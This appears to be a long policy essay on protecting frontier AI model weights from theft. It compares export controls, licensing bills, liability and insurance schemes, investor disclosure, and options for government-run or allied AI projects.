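An export normally has to leave the country. But under the deemed-export rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

The rule fits a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weights file because the weights are the technology itself, as Rozenshtein notes. This part of the June order also came closest to preventing theft. But it could lock out researchers whom the company needs to fix a security problem. Nationality is also a crude guide to who might steal, since Edward Snowden and Harold Martin of Booz Allen were both American.

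A customer who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and left those opinions on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls, and this suggests that BIS did not clearly have that power already.

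Commerce's best argument is probably that access to a model can slowly transfer the technology through distillation, since a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with the older example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code, even though engineers can slowly work back from it to something like the program's source code.

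Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop a hacking tool that export rules already cover. This could justify blocking such answers to foreigners. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

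No court settled the question. Legion, a legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case in July after the department lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The department could therefore use the same legal theory against another developer.

### No hearing and no published standard

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick while the models were still offline. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether other models with similar abilities had faced the same test, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw, and what it must do to get the models back online. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process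 that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, objects that because the parties negotiated the settlement through private letters, other developers still do not know what would trigger or end such an order. She proposes that the government tell the company about the flaw in confidence, give it a fixed time to repair it, and escalate only if the repair fails. She would also require officials to show, before restricting an American model, that people cannot get the same capability from a foreign or openly published model.

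Export law allows this kind of surprise. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets companies challenge decisions in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, but it has no general right to be heard before the order is issued.

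Kessler seemed comfortable with this. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order, which makes that path less voluntary. He expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". The argument for speed and secrecy is reasonable, since hackers could exploit a serious flaw within days and publishing its details would help them. But the government can keep the flaw secret and still publish the standard it applies. It can also act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards. The NRC can already make an urgent order effective immediately, and the operator can then demand a hearing.

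### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. It would require a government review before a developer releases a covered model or a substantially modified version of one. Under the bill's main terms, as MeriTalk reports them, the developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to judge whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

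This is close to a licence to release, but the NSA would judge what a model can do. The duties MeriTalk lists for developers are to provide access and information and to act on the recommendations. They don't include securing the weights. The NSA might still recommend better protection, since it knows a great deal about how states steal files, but a review of dangerous capabilities would give it little basis for insisting. Because the review comes before release, a developer could also avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. If access meant handing over a copy, the bill would create a second place to steal the model from.

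An earlier Senate bill dealt with theft more directly. AGORA's summary, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), describes a review office in the Commerce Department, a ban on deploying risky models, and mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Gottheimer and Lawler could borrow the idea by requiring developers to pass a security inspection before releasing a model or, better, before training it.

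A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow models already in use that it considers too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). That would at least give a shutdown a clearer legal basis than the June letter had.

### What the courts might allow

A general licensing system probably needs a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the President's emergency tariffs. Legion relied on the doctrine in its suit.

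Free speech law is another obstacle. A rule that forces people to get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and American courts are hostile to those. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people create with it, but not its weights. In one of the closest precedents, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the licensing rules set no firm deadline for officials and gave applicants no route to a prompt court decision. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling isn't binding, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

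Even so, it suggests that deadlines and quick appeals would help a licensing law survive. The default release in the American AI Security Act is an advantage here, because officials could not block a model by doing nothing.

Security conditions should be easier to defend legally than most other licence conditions. A rule that a developer must keep its weights on isolated servers governs storage and doesn't stop anyone from speaking. A ban on publishing weights would be more open to legal challenge. If the government classified AI research to keep algorithmic insights secret, Mark and Scher think it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, a very demanding test. So a licence could protect weights with fairly little legal risk, but it would do less to stop a researcher from publishing an insight.

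A company that already holds a licence has a stronger claim to a hearing than one still applying. Outside export law, an agency must usually give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it withdraws a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Mark and Scher expect few due process problems if regulators make clear what a developer is entitled to and when. They worry more that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI.

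### Capture, delay and political use

Regulators sometimes come to see a problem as their industry sees it. After the attacks of September 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a tougher design basis threat, which describes the attack that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. The commission removed some of the weapons from it after the industry objected. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that this made the commission appear to have considered what plants found feasible to defend against, as well as what terrorists might do. An AI regulator could face worse pressure, because the companies it oversees employ many of the people who understand the technology.

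Rasser replies that the June episode was a kind of capture. Amazon, which competes with Anthropic and invests in it, took its complaint privately to a cabinet secretary, and no independent body publicly confirmed the claim before the shutdown. He proposes an agency with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, published findings, several competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress rather than industry fees. These protections would not stop lobbying, but published findings would at least let outsiders see when the agency gave in to it.

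Licensing would cause serious delays for AI if it were as slow as it is for nuclear reactors. Southern Company applied for a licence for two new reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia in March 2008 and received it almost four years later. In 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which would still be far too slow for AI. Rasser wants a 30-day review that runs largely alongside the tests developers already do before release, so it might add little time. For urgent threats, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then impose a temporary order and would have to issue a full written decision within 30 days.

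The agency can meet such deadlines only if it has enough staff, and CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has roughly 30. Under the American AI Security Act, a shortage of reviewers would let models through unchecked. If the law treated silence as a refusal instead, the same shortage would hold up every release. Licensing each company's security every year or two would avoid much of this, because a licensed developer would not have to wait for a new security review each time it finished a model.

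A government can also use a licence to punish a company it dislikes. When Lutnick sent his letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designations in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of spite. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. But Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

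Supporters of licensing answer that a statute would leave less room for favouritism than private letters do, especially if an independent commission made the decisions. But the commission may not stay independent. The NRC's members have fixed terms, yet Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 before his term ended. Without an independent commission, developers would have to rely mainly on the courts, which would need to move much faster than usual. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on them.

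## The case for liability, insurance and disclosure

A licensing agency has to judge a developer's defences before anything goes wrong, and it may lack the staff to do that well. Supporters of liability would leave that judgement to the developer and make it pay if it judges badly. If a company owes damages for whatever thieves do with its stolen model, the harm to outsiders becomes one of its own costs. It will then buy a $20 million control that cuts its expected damages by $50 million, and skip one at the same price that cuts them by only $5 million, without officials having to assess either one.

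Liability also needs no compute threshold, so it can apply to a small company with a dangerous model. It can cover internal models and stolen insights as well as released products. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) think AI policy works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the actor best placed to prevent a harm. For theft from a developer's servers, that actor is the developer, since a potential victim such as a hospital can secure only its own network.

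All this assumes that victims can win in court and that the company can pay what it owes, and both are doubtful for the worst thefts.

### How a victim would sue

Suppose thieves copy a model and use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family would probably sue the developer for negligence, which is mostly a matter of state law. They would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the death.

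American courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from criminals, but they often make an exception for someone whose own conduct created the danger. That exception helps the family because the developer built the model. The developer's lawyers would answer that a duty to everyone a thief might hurt has no limit. Many courts also refuse negligence damages to strangers who lost only money, so a business that closed for a week because of the same attack might recover nothing.

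To show a breach, the family must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 might help a court decide what was reasonable. Matching the precautions of the rest of the industry would not be a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the trade did without radios.

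Causation is the hardest part to prove, because a criminal's actions come between the developer's lapse and the patient's death. The family must show that the attack would not have happened without the theft, but the thieves ran the model on their own computers, so the developer has no record of what they did. The thieves may also have had an openly published model that was nearly as good. Even if the family can prove the link, the developer can argue that the crime was a separate cause that relieves it of responsibility. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1998, in a case that victims of the Oklahoma City bombing brought against the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb.

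The argument is weaker where the crime is what the precaution should have prevented. Equifax, a credit bureau, left a known software flaw unrepaired in 2017, and hackers took the records of about 147 million people. A judge let negligence claims proceed, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with regulators and consumers. The US government later charged four Chinese military officers with the theft, so a state attacker does not automatically excuse the company. But Equifax's victims lost their own data, while the hospital patient is one step further from the theft. Courts have long disagreed about a similar case, whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car is liable when a thief takes it and crashes into someone.

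Many states would also let a jury divide the blame between the developer and the thieves. The developer might then owe only its share, and the family would have little hope of collecting the rest from a foreign intelligence service.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that remain risky even when people take care. A developer would pay however good its security was, so a jury would not need to assess its network defences. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to look for protections that no court yet expects.

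An Alaskan case resembles the theft of an AI model in some ways. In 1973 thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, and the blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. The state's supreme court held in 1978 that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable, even though the thieves had set off the explosion deliberately. But those explosives went off where the companies kept them, while a stolen model would cause harm elsewhere, perhaps years later. It is unclear whether a court would consider storing model weights abnormally dangerous.

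The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. They are poorly suited to theft because a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, which would be easy if thieves copied an internal model before its release.

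American plaintiffs are already testing broader theories of liability. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

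### The Senate's duty of care

"Duty of care", a term from negligence law, became the centre of a Senate negotiation in September 2026 between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that it was unclear what would count as reasonable.

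In both accounts, the developer is accountable to the commerce secretary, and neither account mentions theft of model weights or a right for victims to sue. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Because negligence is mostly state law, a broadly worded ban could take away claims that victims can bring now.

The senators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said in an interview that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By late November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats will control the Senate by then, so Cruz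 will no longer set the committee's agenda.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that thieves steal its model and do $2 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is 0.1 per cent of $2 trillion, or $2 billion a year. The developer would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm, so its own expected loss is at most 0.1 per cent of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.

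Suppose a security measure would remove the risk entirely for $1 billion a year. Society gains $2 billion from it, but the developer saves only $0.5 billion and turns it down. That refusal is plainly negligent by Hand's formula, and a court would presumably say so after the disaster, when most of the victims could no longer collect. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Liability doesn't fully deter such a company. Strict liability would not help, because it would make cases easier for victims to win without increasing what the company can pay.

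Anthropic's listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, which makes it look much richer than the company in the example, but most of that value depends on future sales and would probably vanish after a catastrophe. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The listing added about $79.4 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), for a total of about $211 billion before any spending since June. Anthropic also has roughly $450 billion of cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. In a bankruptcy, the cloud companies would probably claim alongside the victims.

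### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

One solution is to make developers carry insurance. In the example, the $1 billion measure pays for itself only if the developer faces a further $0.5 billion a year in costs without it. Insurance covering $500 billion of harm would add that much, because the insurer would have to charge at least 0.1 per cent of the cover, or $0.5 billion a year. With slightly more cover, the developer would buy the measure, provided that the insurer checked its security and cut the premium to match. The insurer would also have more reason to inspect carefully than auditors in the payment-card industry do, since it loses money if it is too lenient.

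That much cover would be hard to find. All American property and casualty insurers together had roughly $1.1 trillion of capital in reserve at the end of 2024, so this one policy would put nearly half of it at risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate". The company also had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement because its insurance did not fully cover it (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and that settlement is less than a thousandth of the harm in the example.

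Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that when a lapse causes a small harm but could have caused an enormous one, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a lesser theft that does $100 million of damage, a court would have to impose $50 billion in punitive damages each time to add $0.5 billion to the developer's expected yearly cost. The developer could pay that because it would still be in business after the lesser theft.

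American courts might not allow a $50 billion punitive award for a near miss that caused $100 million of actual damage. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will satisfy the Constitution, which suggests a ceiling of about $900 million here. The Court has sometimes counted harm that might have happened, so a larger award might be upheld, but $50 billion would be 500 times the actual damage. Most states also require recklessness or malice for punitive damages. A statute could create a separate charge for near misses, but officials would then have to estimate how large the catastrophe would have been, which is the kind of technical judgement that liability was supposed to avoid.

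### The nuclear compensation system

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until the end of 2065, deals with it in layers:

- The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million.
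- Liability stops at the sum of the two layers, roughly $16 billion for about 95 reactors. Congress would decide whether to provide more.

For serious accidents, operators give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and no accident has yet used the shared layer.

The scheme is better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. If the law capped liability at $16 billion, the developer's expected loss in the example would fall from $0.5 billion a year to $16 million, and the developer would have even less reason to buy the $1 billion measure. Reactor operators take precautions largely because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to. A cap for AI without a similar regulator would probably make security worse.

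The shared layer is more promising. Each operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, so it has reason to care how they run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects every plant. AI developers could do the same, and a careless developer would then put its rivals' money at risk as well as its own. But only about five developers would share the cost, compared with 95 reactors, and they would need inspectors they trust to keep their secrets. The Act also excludes claims arising from acts of war, so an AI version with the same exclusion might not compensate the victims of a hostile state.

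### What insurers exclude

Ordinary cyber insurance already has such a gap. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the American government blamed on Russia's military, cost the drug maker Merck about $1.4 billion. Its property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, most recently in 2023, because they read the exclusions as applying to traditional warfare.

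Insurers have since written clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. Some policies exclude every state cyber operation. A policy that meets only the Lloyd's minimum might still cover a spy agency's quiet copying of model weights, but it probably would not cover a later attack that used the stolen model to shut down a country's power grid. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state attackers, so insurers are unlikely to offer lower premiums to developers that reach those levels.

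Cyber policies also commonly exclude deaths, injuries and the value of stolen trade secrets. General liability policies normally cover injuries, but insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in such policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new policies written for AI cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so they would probably not cover the misuse of a stolen model.

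The insurance market may improve. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* points out that insurers also excluded cyber risks from ordinary policies before a separate market for them developed. That market grew because insurers could learn to set prices from a steady supply of moderate claims. They have no such record for catastrophic model theft, and a compulsory scheme would probably need the government to cover the largest losses.

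### What investors learn

Shareholders could also press a company to protect its secrets, if they know how well it does so. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The attorney general can delay the report if it would endanger national security or public safety. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

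Materiality depends on what matters to investors, so a company need not report a theft that endangers the public but barely affects its share price. The theft of a flagship model's weights would almost certainly be material, but the theft of one algorithmic insight might not be. The rule also does not apply to private companies. OpenAI was private when a hacker took details of its technology from an internal staff forum in early 2023. It told its employees and board, but the public learned of the theft only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

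Anthropic warns investors of many threats in its listing papers. According to CBS News, they include theft by states and insiders, applicants who get hired under false identities, and outsiders who pressure employees into sharing secrets. These are the right threats to list, but companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and a list of possible attackers does not show how well the defences work. Investors would learn much more from a security level confirmed by an outside assessor.

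Investors who disliked the answer could do little except sell. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, as Mowshowitz explains. Shareholders and the SEC can sue over misleading statements. In its best-known case about security, the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, accusing it of misleading investors about its defences. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest the following year.

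## The case for state direction of development

Liability can make a company spend more on security, but the extra spending may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Supporters of state direction think that no company can hold off a determined state on its own, and that the most dangerous AI work should therefore happen inside a government-run security perimeter.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expected companies to be close to superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, by the end of the decade, and thought a lead of a few months might decide a war. He therefore expected China's spies to make stealing the models' weights their top priority. To stop them, he wrote, researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work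 in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave, and data centres would need physical protection. He thought a private company probably couldn't manage this without the intelligence agencies, and that security alone was reason enough for a government project.

He also argued that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He thought regulation would be too slow, because officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run for safety just as they learned that China had stolen the weights.

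Aschenbrenner presented all this mainly as a prediction. He expected the US government to be debating a Manhattan Project for AI by about 2026 or 2027 and to have one under way by 2028. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project in 2024 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). There was still no such project in early December 2026, though the 2028 date he predicted had not passed.

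Others have made the security argument since. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer, which is hard to check because successful espionage is rarely detected. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, makes a more measured claim in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He says that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but are very unlikely to get them to SL5.

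All of this is a stronger argument for state help than for state ownership. Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 podcast, which *Control Plane* quotes, that "at the very least" intelligence agencies need to run the developers' security. The agencies could do that without owning a model or deciding which models to train. The case for going further depends on his claims about command and speed, which matter much less if AI turns out to be less powerful than he expects.

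Aschenbrenner hasn't become more cautious about timing. His November letter to his hedge fund's investors predicted superintelligence in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). Anthropic is now one of the fund's largest investments, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (Hindustan Times), so he has a financial interest in how a state project would treat private shareholders.

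### Five forms of state control

The table lists the forms roughly from light to heavy control, with the allied project last because it adds other governments. Few proposals answer all four questions, so the table shows the most likely arrangement for each form.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the staff | Who sets security | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security at private sites | The developer | The developer, with some government security staff | The agencies and the developer together | The developer |
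| Public-private partnership | The companies or a joint venture | Mostly the companies | The government, through the contract | Whichever partner the contract names |
| Government-owned plant run by a contractor | The government, or a developer that uses the plant | The contractor | The department that owns the plant | The contractor to the department, and the department to Congress |
| Single national project | The government | The government and its contractors | The government | The project's leaders, to the President and Congress |
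| Allied joint project | The partners, under an agreement | Mostly companies from the member countries | American security agencies | The United States, to its allies |

If the state provides security at private sites, the developer keeps its business and gets expert protection. IFP wants intelligence agencies to watch specifically for plots to steal or sabotage AI systems, and to give key company staff security clearances faster so that they can read the warnings. But a developer could ignore the advice unless a law or contract made it binding. If it followed the advice and still lost its weights, it could blame the agency.

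Aschenbrenner expects something like a public-private partnership. Cloud providers, developers and the government would form a joint venture, which might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian versions, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this arrangement the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, while Aschenbrenner says it need not be literal nationalisation. Both descriptions are fair, because shareholders would keep their shares but the companies would no longer decide alone what to train.

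The state can protect a dangerous model in a government-owned facility without buying the company that made it. The developer could keep legal ownership and run the model on guarded government computers. The facility's contractor could lose part of its fee for a breach, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. Only copies inside the facility would be protected, so the developer would have to delete all others or move them there.

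A single national project has the simplest chain of responsibility, because one organisation owns the weights, sets the rules and runs the defences. But it also has the fewest outsiders with a reason to report weak defences.

### A project with allies

Belfield proposes the allied project alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to control advanced chips. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project ranks first for security, followed by the allied one and then the private one. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The private project ranks first only for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and they don't show how large the gaps between the projects are.

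Belfield models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and in which allies got access partly according to what they paid. The computers would be in the United States, and the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting the other partners. Allies would still have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Allies could withdraw if the United States ran the project badly. The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance, and would absorb private projects only if the pilot went well.

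Having more partners also gives spies more places to get in. Belfield answers that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. But the F-35 is an awkward model because, as Ladish points out, Chinese hackers stole many of its plans by starting with less secure contractors.

### The legal tools

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders, and gives him some control over the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use these powers to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation without a change of owner, but lawyers dispute whether the Act allows it, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

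The Act is better suited to buying things than to running a company. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a firm can usually refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply. The government could therefore fairly easily demand priority access to a model or a data centre, but an order to rebuild a developer's security would have a weaker legal basis. The Act also protects companies from liability for harm caused by obeying an order, so victims of a theft might lose their claim against a developer that had followed the government's instructions. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic before he designated the company a supply-chain risk.

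The President can no longer requisition property under the Act, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Full nationalisation would therefore probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require fair compensation. Belfield expects the price to reach trillions of dollars, which is plausible given that Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

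Classification is similarly limited, because the executive order that governs it covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. Privately trained weights are therefore normally unclassified. The government could change that by paying for the training or taking control of the project. Staff would then need clearances, and anyone who leaked the weights could face prosecution.

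Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about their design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no government ties. Congress could write a similar law for AI, although free speech law would make it hard to apply to research papers. A narrower law, the Invention Secrecy Act, lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. It would rarely cover algorithmic insights, because a developer that wants to keep an insight as a trade secret doesn't apply for a patent.

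The government could also increase its control in stages, according to what a model can do. A developer might start by letting government teams test its defences. If a model passed a danger threshold, the developer would have to move its weights to a guarded site. Past a higher threshold, officials would have to approve each training run. The developer would own the model throughout. Congress would probably have to authorise the later stages, but the state would avoid taking over models that turned out to be fairly harmless.

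Two recent deals show that state ownership and state control can be separate. In 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the President veto certain decisions even though the government does not own the company. Two months later it agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel, a chipmaker, without a seat on the board. A veto over where a developer stores its model weights would do more for security than a large, passive shareholding.

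The political debate has been mostly about ownership. Trump said in June 2026 that he was open to the government owning part of the AI companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to expropriate them. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said it might be better for a government to build the most advanced AI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

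### The Super Intelligence Force

The federal Super Intelligence Force has no announced role in securing developers. Besides raising the question of breach reporting, its charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not work as an AI research laboratory. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)), but he announced a panel of officials who coordinate other agencies.

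That could change. Clayton, its head, also oversees the intelligence agencies that could warn developers about spies, and another of its leaders is the Pentagon's technology chief (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). Its report, due around the start of February 2027, could recommend such help.

### Rivals and researchers

Some critics doubt that the state needs to do more than buy AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly just buy all three. The comparison is weaker when the concern is theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. But it is a fair reply to the claim that military importance alone must lead to nationalisation.

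A national project might also frighten other countries into racing harder. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a struggle for national survival, Aschenbrenner helps create the dangerous world he claims only to predict. Belfield thinks a rival that expected to lose the race could submit, negotiate or threaten force, and that fear of a surprise attack would make threats more likely. He would include allies in the project partly because several governments would be hard to persuade to join a secret attack. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He would reply that rivals will race anyway, and that leaving the weights easy to steal helps them.

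Losing staff is a more immediate problem. Government sites often require citizenship, and investigators ask about finances, drug use and sexual history. Many employees would have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to travel. Belfield expects this to damage recruitment and slow research considerably. Employees who left would also take algorithmic insights with them, perhaps to a foreign competitor.

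Another good reason for researchers to dislike the vetting is that Chinese hackers once stole 22 million government personnel records, including people's answers on clearance forms. The best response is to require clearances only for people with access to the weights or the most sensitive insights, and to let everyone else work much as they do now. Government involvement has a clear advantage here because a company may be unable to adopt some of these rules by itself. American employers generally can't reject people for not being citizens unless the government requires it.

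### Concentrated power

A government that controlled the most powerful AI could use it to spy on opponents or stay in office illegally. Aschenbrenner replies that someone will hold this power, and that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain a president far better than anything restrains a company's chief executive. But he also says that a chief executive could seize power without employees' help once AI does most of their work. The same is true of a president, who would face a much weaker check if AI systems replaced the people who might refuse an order.

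Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea, suggests some replacements. Congress would create a board of technical experts that could block the training of a new model or an expansion of what a model is allowed to do. The project would also plan for an attempted power grab by insiders. The board would be a serious check only if the President couldn't dismiss its members at will, and the removal of a nuclear regulator in 2025 suggests he might try.

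### Who checks the state

When the state is owner, regulator and customer at once, it has to report and punish its own failures. The old Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it was too lenient with the industry. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A national AI project would recreate the same conflict, and officials could also hide an embarrassing breach by classifying it.

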